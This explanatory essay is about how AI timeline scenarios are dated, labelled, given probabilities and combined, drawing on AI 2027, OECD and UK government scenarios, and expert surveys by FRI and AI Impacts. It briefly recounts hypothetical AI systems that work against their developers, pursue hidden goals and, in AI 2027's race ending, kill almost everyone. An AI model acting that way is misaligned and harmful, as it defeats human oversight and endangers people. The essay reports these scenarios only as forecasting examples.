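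The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, repeats in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* his earlier view that there was a "vastly higher probability" of events turning out differently from *AI 2027*. That is true, but it would be equally true of a detailed story in which AI progress stalled. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, agrees that its details were unlikely. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he recalled giving a chance of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story.

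It is more useful to ask about the broad class of futures that a story represents. Marcus also did this when he wrote that AGI would not come in 2027. Regardless of the story's details, that claim conflicts with the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, which gave TED-AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028.

### The likeliest next step

A scenario written by repeatedly adding the most likely next event will usually reach the milestone too early, even though each step looks reasonable. This happens because the most likely lengths of right-skewed stages add up to less than the likely total, as they did in the ten-stage project.

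The method also leaves out surprises. On the podcast, Lifland imagined that some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for each month will never include it, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Leaving out setbacks, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, makes the story too fast, while leaving out breakthroughs makes it too slow.

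Which scenario is most likely also depends on how the writer divides up the possibilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an advanced AI will have the goals its developers intended, and a 60% chance that it will have one of six other goals, each equally likely. If the writer compares all seven possibilities, the intended goals are the most likely, at 40% against 10% for each of the others. But if the writer first decides whether the AI will have the intended goals at all, they will conclude that it probably won't, and write a scenario about one of the other six.

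Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* tried to give the most likely answers to the biggest questions, then filled in details that were known to be unlikely. Looking back, he thought it probably should have included more surprises, though each one would have been easy for critics to attack.

It is safer to take a scenario's date from a forecast first and then write a story that fits it, including any delays. That is hard if the forecast comes late. *AI 2027* estimated growth in computing power early and put the numbers straight into the story. Its timelines forecast came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Lifland said that this forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning and led to few changes in the story.

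### Why *AI 2027* is set in 2027

Work on AI 2027 started in early 2024, when lead author Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was around 2031. Everyone on the team still thought 2027 was the most likely year or close to it. The 2027 date therefore started as Kokotajlo's median, but by publication it was near all the authors' modes and earlier than their medians.

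Lifland has defended the choice. He thinks it is fine to set a scenario at the mode if the date is between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. He also says that the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that giving one person the final say seemed better than writing by committee.

The percentile part of this rule isn't very strict. In the invented forecast, the 15th percentile is March 2029 and the 85th is the end of 2047. Two writers who shared that forecast could publish "AI 2029" and "AI 2047" and both follow the rule. Readers therefore rely almost entirely on the other part, which requires authors to state where the date falls in their forecast.

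The authors were open that 2027 wasn't their median forecast, but the title reached many people who never read the explanation. The subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's launch post, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", is a fair summary, but people remember *AI 2027*. Lifland said on the podcast that the name led people to focus on the date more than the authors had expected, and that some were annoyed to find that it wasn't the median. Other critics worry that if 2027 passes without superhuman AI, people may decide that the authors are always wrong and ignore the rest of the warning. These critics would have preferred a story set in 2029 or 2030.

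There is also a good case for choosing an early year. People should hear about a one-in-five chance that something dangerous will happen by 2027, even though it probably won't happen that soon. A warning set at the median date doesn't help in the half of cases where the danger comes earlier. The government in the safeguards example planned for the 20th percentile for this reason. Lifland thinks that many readers of *AI 2027* came away with a more accurate idea of how soon advanced AI could arrive.

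That argument justifies setting the story in an early year, but not putting the year in the title without a probability. A subtitle such as "A scenario with about a one-in-five chance of happening this fast" would have given the same warning and been much harder to mistake for a prediction. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which makes the choice of year look better, but someone who saw only the title in 2025 couldn't tell how likely the authors thought the scenario was.

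### Fast, safe and good

"Optimistic" is a bad label for an AI scenario because people use it for different things. An investor might call an early date optimistic, while someone who worries about losing control of AI might use the word for a late one. An economist might mean fast growth with few job losses.

Scenarios need separate labels for speed and outcome, as the two endings of *AI 2027* show. The endings share one story until signs emerge that the leading AI is working against its developers, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races ahead and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design, and keeps its AI under control. AI advances very quickly in both endings, but only the first is a disaster. The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They included the other partly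 to work out what success would require and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too certain.

Britain's Government Office for Science sorts its scenarios by how quickly AI improves up to 2030, and separately describes what happens to security, jobs and the economy.

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Security measures contain most harms, but there is little economic gain |
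| Open Frontier | Slows | Harmful uses are widespread and many people lose their jobs |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | The economy booms and people stay involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Productivity rises sharply, but job losses are widespread and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | The economy grows strongly, but AI systems with hidden goals pose severe risks |

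Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 out of 5 for AI capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2. Even a capability score of 1 means AI much better than the systems of mid-2026, so "slow" doesn't mean that progress has stopped. The office also scores each scenario on four other scales, including job displacement and international cooperation. Adding up the scores would make no sense, because a high score is good on the security scale but bad on the job displacement scale.

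Very few writers use "best case" and "worst case" literally, to mean that no outcome could be better or worse. If they mean a percentile, they should give it and say what it measures, since the worst tenth of futures for employment may not be the worst tenth for security.

A scenario's percentile can also be badly wrong if the writer builds the scenario one piece at a time. Suppose a "best case" combines outcomes for growth, safety and international cooperation that are each in the best tenth of possibilities. If the three are independent, the chance of getting all three is one in a thousand. If they tend to go together, the chance is higher, but it can't be more than one in ten.

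A clear label for a story based on the invented forecast might be "Early arrival (10% chance by September 2028), followed by a failure of safeguards (no probability estimated)." A writer who has no percentile can say, "This is a very bad case, meant for testing emergency plans. We haven't estimated how likely it is."

### Whether scenarios need probabilities

Climate scientists have argued for more than 20 years about whether to give scenarios probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It called them all "equally valid" and gave none a probability. It also warned readers not to treat any scenario as a mean or median, or to infer how likely each one was from their spread.

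The climate scientist Stephen Schneider thought that experts should supply the probabilities. IPCC (2007) summarises the argument that if experts don't estimate the chances, decision-makers will do it themselves, without experts' methods for controlling common biases. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic had been the lead author of the 2000 scenarios.

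Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) later argued against relying on agreed probabilities in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They argue that climate policy involves "deep uncertainty", meaning that people don't know, or can't agree on, which model is right, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. Under those conditions, experts' probabilities may describe the world badly, and politicians will tend to believe whichever probabilities suit their existing priorities.

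Lempert and colleagues suggest starting with the policy instead:

1. Choose a policy and run it through thousands of scenarios on a computer.
2. Separate the scenarios in which it does well from those in which it does badly.
3. Find out what the bad ones have in common, and look for a cheap way to protect against them.
4. For the dangers that remain, work out how likely they would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

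The last step uses probabilities again, but only as a threshold. Suppose a government can spend 10 units on safeguards that will prevent a loss of 50 units if an AI milestone arrives before 2030, and that are useless otherwise. The safeguards are worth buying if the chance of arrival before 2030 is above 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. Ministers whose estimates range from 30% to 60% can all vote for the safeguards without agreeing on an estimate.

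The method is less helpful when people disagree about which side of the threshold they are on. A minister shown the invented forecast's 23% chance of arrival before 2030 would want to know how far to trust that number. If one adviser says 5% and another says 60%, the government still has to decide whom to believe. Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach also involves subjective choices, such as which models and policies to include. They think ordinary probabilities are probably more useful when scientists can set firm limits on a problem, or when there are few ways to protect against several dangers at once.

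Schneider was right that other people would supply the missing probabilities. By 2007, according to the IPCC, many studies had produced probabilities for future climate and economic conditions. Readers can also assume, without noticing, that every scenario in a set is equally likely. The odds then depend on how many scenarios of each kind the set contains. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) bases the conclusion in its title on experts' own estimates.

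Leaving out a scenario's probability is reasonable when the scenario is only for stress-testing, especially if protecting against it is cheap. It is much harder to justify for a story with a year in its title, because readers will assume its writers consider that year likely.

### Official AI scenarios

The main official AI scenario sets published in 2026 don't include probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, sets out four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenario names describe only speed, so readers are unlikely to mistake them for a judgment on whether the outcome is good. The paper gives no probabilities because the future of AI is too uncertain and the experts consulted had little confidence in their own predictions.

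The Government Office for Science puts the likelihood of its scenarios outside the scope of its report. It argues that more data or calculation can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new, so that officials can use them to test new policies. Any probability given to a scenario would depend on that assumption.

A good set of scenarios for provoking thought will include some unlikely futures, which is another reason not to treat the scenarios in such a set as equally likely. When the office chose its first five scenarios, in 2023, it started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It removed the ones that didn't make sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations,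 also offers five scenarios, chosen partly to be varied and thought-provoking.

Treating every scenario in a set as equally likely would also produce probabilities that depend on the choice of set rather than on evidence about AI. Accelerating progress would have a 25% chance in the OECD's set of four scenarios and a 20% chance in the British set of five. Progress would have a 50% chance of stalling or slowing in the OECD set and a 40% chance of slowing in the British one.

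Both organisations give some hints about likelihood. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the OECD's experts mostly expected results in line with "slows" or "continues", though they thought a wide range was plausible. The British report finds that AI will "likely" work with more autonomy by 2030. These hints are useful, but a reader can't tell whether the experts' favoured scenarios have a combined chance of 60% or 95%.

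Scenarios without probabilities can also go out of date without anyone noticing. The OECD's paper used information up to October 2025, and in its "stalls" scenario, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was then and can do a range of tasks that take people hours. By November 2026, the newest models could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level than the paper describes. Anyone who still gave the original scenario a 25% chance would be making a mistake that a dated, regularly updated probability might have prevented.

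Some organisations do estimate probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* looks only three years ahead, includes probability assessments, and asks readers to comment on them. A short horizon makes estimating probabilities easier because forecasters can soon check their estimates against what happened.

A reader who wanted to add probabilities to the British set would first have to define groups that don't overlap, such as ranges of AI capability at the end of 2030, and that together cover every possible level of capability. The reader couldn't divide 100% among the five scenarios themselves, because the office expects the real future to include elements of each and says that one scenario could turn into another. The OECD paper similarly says that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, and that its four scenarios don't cover every plausible future.

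## Giving scenarios probabilities and combining them

A forecaster who gives each scenario a probability, or weight, can combine them into one overall forecast. This works only if the scenarios stand for classes of futures that don't overlap and together cover every possibility, so that exactly one class comes true and the weights add up to 100%.

AI scenarios often overlap because each more advanced one includes the ones before it. Suppose three scenarios describe slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Someone gives a 90% chance that AI will be able to do everything in the slow scenario, 50% for the moderate one and 14% for the rapid one. These probabilities are sensible even though they add up to 154%, because an AI that reaches the rapid scenario also reaches the other two. Subtracting gives the probabilities of four outcomes that don't overlap: 10% for falling short of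 the slow scenario, 40% for reaching slow but not moderate, 36% for reaching moderate but not rapid, and 14% for reaching rapid.

Surveys can avoid the subtraction by asking which scenario will be the closest match. The answers then add up to 100%, but a scenario can be the closest match without happening. If outcomes between two neighbouring scenarios split evenly, the same person should give "slow" a 30% chance of being closest, "moderate" 38% and "rapid" 32%. This person gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance of happening, so a headline about a "32% chance of rapid progress" would more than double that probability.

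A set of scenarios can also omit some possibilities. If three scenarios have weights of 30%, 40% and 20%, the other 10% belongs to "something else". Scaling the weights up to about 33%, 44% and 22% makes them sum to 100%, but every result then assumes that one of the three scenarios happens.

### A forecast of votes

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute showed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but rarely solves hard research problems. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days.

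The institute asked the panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. It didn't ask how likely each scenario was. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% "slow". But the report by Murphy and colleagues presented the 23% as the chance of the rapid scenario, and the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), originally gave both numbers as chances. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* then reported the result as the experts' verdict on technology leaders' predictions of rapid progress.

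Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected, among other things, that the announcement left out the words "best matching" and that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote could easily have a 90% chance of winning.

The table shows how four panellists could all give the same answer while holding very different beliefs about AI.

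| Chance that progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 86% | 16% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

In the row that starts with 10%, for example, the expected share is 0.1 × 86% + 0.9 × 16% = 23%. An expected vote share is the probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". It equals the chance of rapid progress if the panel always agrees and is always right, but otherwise the two match only by coincidence.

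The question also didn't say which summary of the vote share to give, such as the most likely value or the average. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance expects nearly all of them to say so or nearly none, so the most likely share is about 100% but the average is 51%. In December 2025, titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* that the institute planned to score the answers by squared error, which favours the average. Few people filling in a long survey would work out that they should therefore give the average.

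Asking which scenario the panel will choose most often produces a probability for the panel's choice, not for rapid progress itself. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel will recognise it 90% of the time, and will wrongly choose "rapid" 20% of the time when progress is slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%.

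One of the report's authors defended the question in the discussion under Bouchard's post. Nobody can measure the "general level of AI progress" objectively, so the institute planned to settle the question by what the panel says in 2030. This method, called intersubjective resolution, lets researchers score the forecasts and reward the good ones. Ezra Karger of the institute added that if an expert will say "rapid" whatever happens, it is useful to ask that expert what the others will say. titotal accepted that scoring is valuable but replied that a single question can't separate someone's view of AI from their view of the panel. The defence justifies asking the question, but not reporting the answers as probabilities of the scenarios.

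By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report and the announcement. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid", and no longer present the 23% as a probability of rapid progress. Even the corrected sentence may be slightly wrong, because at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others may also have given their own probabilities. Karger thought the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. titotal suggested asking experts separately for their own probability of each scenario, the chance that the panel will choose it most often, and the share of the panel that will recognise it if it happens.

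Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one includes robots that can load a dishwasher, and Bouchard put the chance of everything in it arriving by the end of 2030 at less than one in 1,000. The report's author replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The software part of the scenario has proved more realistic than Bouchard expected, since the newest models can already do week-long software tasks. But a respondent would have had to choose "slow" whether they expected AI to stop improving in 2025 or everything in that scenario to come true, so we can't tell from the 28% how many experts expected progress to stall.

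### Combining the scenarios

Once the weights are real probabilities, two rules combine the scenarios. The law of total probability gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by any date:

P(arrived by *t*) = *w*₁ × P(arrived by *t* in scenario 1) + *w*₂ × P(arrived by *t* in scenario 2) + …

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the weights. The law of total expectation does the same for the average:

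mean = *w*₁ × (mean in scenario 1) + *w*₂ × (mean in scenario 2) + …

The combined distribution is called a mixture. Suppose a forecaster has an early, a middle and a late scenario for some milestone, starting from 1 January 2027. The weights are 20%, 50% and 30%. Within each scenario, the waiting time is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.5, and the medians are 2, 6 and 25 years. The chance of arrival within ten years is

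0.2 × 99.9% + 0.5 × 84.7% + 0.3 × 3.3% = 63%.

The median of the mixture is 6.8 years. Forecasters who want one date are often tempted to average the scenarios' medians instead, which gives 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 25 = 10.9 years.

| | Weighted average of the three scenarios' figures | True figure for the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 5.7 years | 1.9 years |
| Median | 10.9 years | 6.8 years |
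| Mean | 12.4 years | 12.4 years |
| 90th percentile | 20.7 years | 31.0 years |

As with the ten-stage project, only the means combine correctly. A forecaster who averaged the medians would report even odds of arrival by November 2037, but their own scenarios imply a 66% chance by then and even odds by October 2033.

The mixture's median hardly depends on how late the late scenario is. If we move that scenario's median from 25 years to 100, the average of the medians rises from 10.9 years to 33.4, but the mixture's median moves by less than two weeks, because nearly all of the late scenario's probability was already after the mixture's median.

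Averaging the percentiles distorts the range even more. The resulting 80% interval is 5.7 to 20.7 years, but the mixture gives only a 37% chance of arrival in that period. Because the scenarios are alternatives, a proper interval has to extend into the range of both the early scenario and the late one.

The first rule still works when a scenario includes a chance that the milestone never arrives. If that chance is 10% in the late scenario, the overall chance of "never" is 0.3 × 10% = 3%. The second rule doesn't work in this case, because the late scenario no longer has an ordinary mean.

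Forecasters also have to update the weights as time passes, or they will keep counting early arrivals that can no longer happen. Suppose three years pass without the milestone arriving. Under the early scenario, the chance of waiting that long was only 21%, compared with 92% under the middle one and nearly 100% under the late one. Multiplying each weight by its scenario's chance and rescaling to 100% cuts the early scenario's weight from 20% to 5% and raises the other two to 57% and 38%.

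### Two peaks

A mixture of three scenarios doesn't always have three peaks. In the example above, the probability curve peaks less than two years from the start and falls from then on, because the scenarios overlap and the later ones are spread over more years.

Scenarios that are far apart produce separate peaks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that current methods will reach the milestone, with a median of 3 years, and a 50% chance that it will take a new approach, with a median of 30 years. If the log standard deviation is 0.25 in both cases, the combined probability curve peaks in late 2029 and again in early 2055. The mean is 17 years, at the start of 2044, but there is less than a 3% chance that the milestone will arrive within three years of that date.

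The median, usually the best single date, isn't much better here. It is 9.5 years, in mid-2036, which is also in the gap between the peaks. It is also very sensitive to the weights: 4.2 years with a 55% weight on current methods, and 21.5 years with 45%. Few people can tell whether they believe something at 45% or 55%, but that difference moves the date by 17 years. A forecaster whose distribution has two peaks should report both scenarios with their weights: "There's about a 50% chance that current methods will work, probably by the early 2030s. Otherwise I'd expect to wait until the 2050s."

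### The economists' scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the panel's three scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to study how AI might affect the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast economic growth, employment and other outcomes under each one. They also gave unconditional forecasts, which reflected all their beliefs about AI and the rest of the economy.

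This time the question did ask for a probability. Respondents imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and gave the chance that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Apart from ties, exactly one scenario can be the most common choice, so these percentages can serve as probability weights. But each is the chance that more experts would judge that scenario the closest of the three than would choose either of the others, not the chance that it will happen as described. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper, explains this distinction in its detailed findings, but its opening summary gives a 14% chance of the rapid scenario "materializing".

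The survey also showed respondents the average answers from the earlier vote-share question, which were about 30% for "slow", 48% for "moderate" and 22% for "rapid". Someone who firmly expected the experts to split that way should have given "moderate" close to a 100% chance of being the most common choice. The economists' average of 47% may reflect real uncertainty about AI, but it is suspiciously close to the 48% they had been shown.

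The weights varied a lot between economists and may have changed quickly. The middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. The panel included different people and answered later than many of the main survey's respondents, and either difference could explain the gap. In the panel's spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked for timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario, treating it as a milestone whose date can be forecast.

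### Checking whether the parts add up

The economists' median forecast was economic growth of 2.5% a year, both in the five years to 2030 and in the five years to 2050. For the later period, they expected 3.5% if AI progress up to 2030 had been rapid. Readers can apply the law of total expectation to the paper's tables to check whether the scenario forecasts and weights are consistent with the unconditional forecasts.

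| Economists' median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
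| Yearly growth in labour productivity, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |

The growth and wealth forecasts fit very well. The checks that Karger and colleagues ran didn't guarantee this. They removed a forecast if the unconditional figure was outside the range of the three scenario figures and the respondent didn't revise it, but any figure inside the range could stay. They also compared each unconditional forecast with the weighted average. According to the formula in the paper, they queried the forecast only if the difference was more than five times the forecast.

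The other rows fit less well. The economists' median unconditional forecast for labour productivity was the same as their median for the slow scenario, although they gave the other two scenarios a combined chance of 61%. This match could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the unconditional median runs from 2.0% to 2.5%. The gap is larger for the AI experts' growth forecasts for 2045–2049, where their weights and scenario medians imply 3.7% a year but their unconditional median was 3.0%.

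We should expect some mismatch, because the law applies to means and the table contains medians. The difference matters little for economic growth. With bell curves about as wide as those the economists described, the mixture for 2025–2029 has a median of 2.43% and a mean of 2.47%. The difference matters more for work hours, where the rapid scenario is far above the others. If the forecast within each scenario were lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.5, the median of the mixture would be 11.5%, compared with 12.6% for the average of the medians. That would explain a little under half of the gap.

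Even means can fail to add up when they come from a group. Karger and colleagues give an example with two invented forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Mean growth if rapid | Mean growth if not | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

Their overall means average 3.6%. Averaging each column first gives a 25% chance of rapid progress, 7.0% growth if it happens and 2.2% if it doesn't, which combine to only 3.4%. This loses the connection between A's higher probability of rapid progress and A's higher growth forecast for it. Weighting each person's growth forecast by the probability they give the scenario keeps that connection. A's forecast for rapid progress then gets four times the weight of B's, because A thinks it is four times as likely. The averages become 7.6% for rapid progress and 2.24% for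 slower progress, which combine to 3.6%.

Forecasters can check their own ranges in a similar way. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and growth above 6% a 50% chance if it happens, must give growth above 6% at least a 15% chance overall. Their unconditional 90th percentile therefore can't be below 6%. When Karger and colleagues fitted curves to people's answers, they had to drop 7% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and 38% of the public's, because the unconditional range was too narrow to be consistent with the other answers. Some of these failures may have come from the shape of the curves rather than from inconsistent beliefs.

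### How much the scenarios explain

Scenario weights are most useful when knowing which scenario had come true would remove much of the uncertainty. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures this because it splits neatly in two:

total variance = average variance within the scenarios + variance of the scenarios' means.

In the timeline example with medians of 2, 6 and 25 years, differences between the scenarios account for 60% of the variance. In the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, they account for only 5%. Learning whether AI progress had been rapid would therefore leave the economists, on average, nearly as unsure about growth. The standard deviation of their combined forecast is 1.5 percentage points, which falls only to 1.4 if progress isn't rapid and rises to 2.0 if it is.

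Karger and colleagues split each part again, into the uncertainty that individual economists expressed and the disagreement between them.

| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios: individual uncertainty | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Within scenarios: disagreement | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Between scenarios: individual uncertainty | 4.9% | 3.5% |
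| Between scenarios: disagreement | 0.3% | 0.2% |

They conclude that economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable AI will be. Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, writing that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics".

The economists disagreed widely about how likely the scenarios were, but this had little effect on their growth forecasts because they expected rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point a year to growth. If one economist gave rapid progress a 5% chance and another gave it 40%, that difference would move their growth forecasts apart by only about a third of a point.

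The method also misses some of the differences between scenarios. Karger and colleagues asked for ranges only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, so they had to combine "slow" and "moderate" into one class. Adding back the difference between the economists' medians for those two raises the between-scenario share for growth from 5% to 8–9%, which is still small. Respondents may also have pictured different things under the same label, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. But respondents who departed from the scenarios in their written explanations mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

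### What a weighted average can hide

The most important scenario can have so low a weight that it barely affects the average. If we leave out the rapid scenario and rescale the weights of the other two, the economists' weighted forecast for growth to 2030 falls only from 2.5% to 2.3%, and their forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 rises only from 57.6% to 58.0%. Someone who saw only the averages could easily conclude that rapid progress wasn't worth planning for.

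The forecast for the rapid scenario alone is very different. In that scenario, the economists' 80% interval for labour force participation in 2050 was 45.5% to 61%, and their combined forecast gave about a 14% chance that it would be below 45%. The rapid scenario itself has a 14% chance, so the overall chance is about 2%. With today's population, a fall in participation from 62% to 45% would mean about 46 million fewer people working or looking for work. A 2% chance is small, but a government that runs unemployment insurance would want to know about it.

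Averaging the scenarios is misleading when harm grows faster than the quantity being averaged. Suppose that helping workers adjust would cost 1 unit after slow progress, 2 after moderate progress and 100 after rapid progress. A planner who averages the scenarios first will get roughly moderate progress and set aside 2 units. A planner who instead averages the costs, weighted by each scenario's probability, gets 0.39 × 1 + 0.47 × 2 + 0.14 × 100, or about 15 units. More than 90% of that comes from the rapid scenario. The second method gives the correct expected cost, but the government would never actually pay 15 units. It needs to know that the cost will probably be 1 or 2 units, with about a one-in-seven chance of 100.

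Broad classes can also hide extreme cases. "Closest to rapid" has no upper limit, so it includes futures far beyond anything in the scenario. The author who defended the panel's question wrote that it wasn't designed to capture extreme possibilities and that other questions in the survey captured them better. If an extreme case would change what readers should do, the forecaster should give it a separate class, even if its weight is only 1% or 2%.

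When a low-weight scenario could change a decision, forecasters should report its weight and consequences alongside the average. The economists could do this in two sentences: "We expect the economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. But there's about a 14% chance that AI progress by 2030 will be closest to our rapid scenario, in which case annual growth around 2050 could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%, and the share of adults in the labour force could fall below 50%."

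## Summarising many forecasters at once

Each forecaster in a survey is unsure of the date, and the forecasters also disagree with one another. A summary that reports only one of these kinds of uncertainty will make the date look more certain than it is.

Suppose three invented experts, Ana, Ben and Clara, forecast the same milestone on 1 January 2027. Each uses a lognormal waiting time with a log standard deviation of 0.8, and none gives any chance that the milestone never arrives. Their medians are 14, 15 and 16 years, so a journalist could truthfully write that the experts' median dates run from January 2041 to January 2043. But Ben's 80% interval runs from May 2032 to October 2068, and the other two have similar intervals. On average, the experts give only a 7% chance that the milestone will arrive between January 2041 and January 2043.

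The same goes for the middle half of a larger group's medians. It shows where half of the experts put their even-odds date, and it can be very narrow even if every expert is very unsure. A single forecaster's range can be wide. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, an undated post, puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so the middle half of one person's probability covers 18 years.

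Now suppose Ana changes her median to 3 years and Clara changes hers to 30, while Ben keeps his at 15. The medians run from January 2030 to January 2057, but a chart of the typical expert's uncertainty wouldn't change. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reproduces such a chart from the survey of economists by Karger and colleagues. The line shows the median of everyone's 50th percentiles, and the shaded band runs from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th. For our three experts, both versions of that chart would show Ben's forecast, so a reader couldn't tell whether the experts nearly agreed or had medians 27 years apart.

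A good summary therefore needs both kinds of spread and should word them differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on a survey from late 2025, has an example of each. It shows a typical expert's uncertainty about top AI companies' value per employee in 2026: the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be $13 million or less, and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. It also shows disagreement between forecasters. The top quarter of superforecasters predicted that AI would score at least 60% on a hard programming test by 2030, while the median expert predicted 33%. That gap doesn't show how sure any of them were.

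### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 replies (15%).

Because 85% of invitees did not reply, the sample could easily be unrepresentative. AI Impacts argues in its methods *FAQ* that any bias is probably small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as invitees overall, and Grace and colleagues found that they expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. If they had replied at the normal rate, the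 survey's forecast would probably have been slightly earlier.

The survey asked random groups of respondents about either all tasks or all occupations. It also asked for the forecast in two formats. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years for tasks, or 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations.

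These are the median answers to each question.

| | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

People who named years gave much earlier forecasts than people who named probabilities. For all tasks, Grace and colleagues' combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years (2040) in the first format and 34 years (2057) in the second. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted them equally, which gave 2047. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks made an even bigger difference, since the same method then gave 2116.

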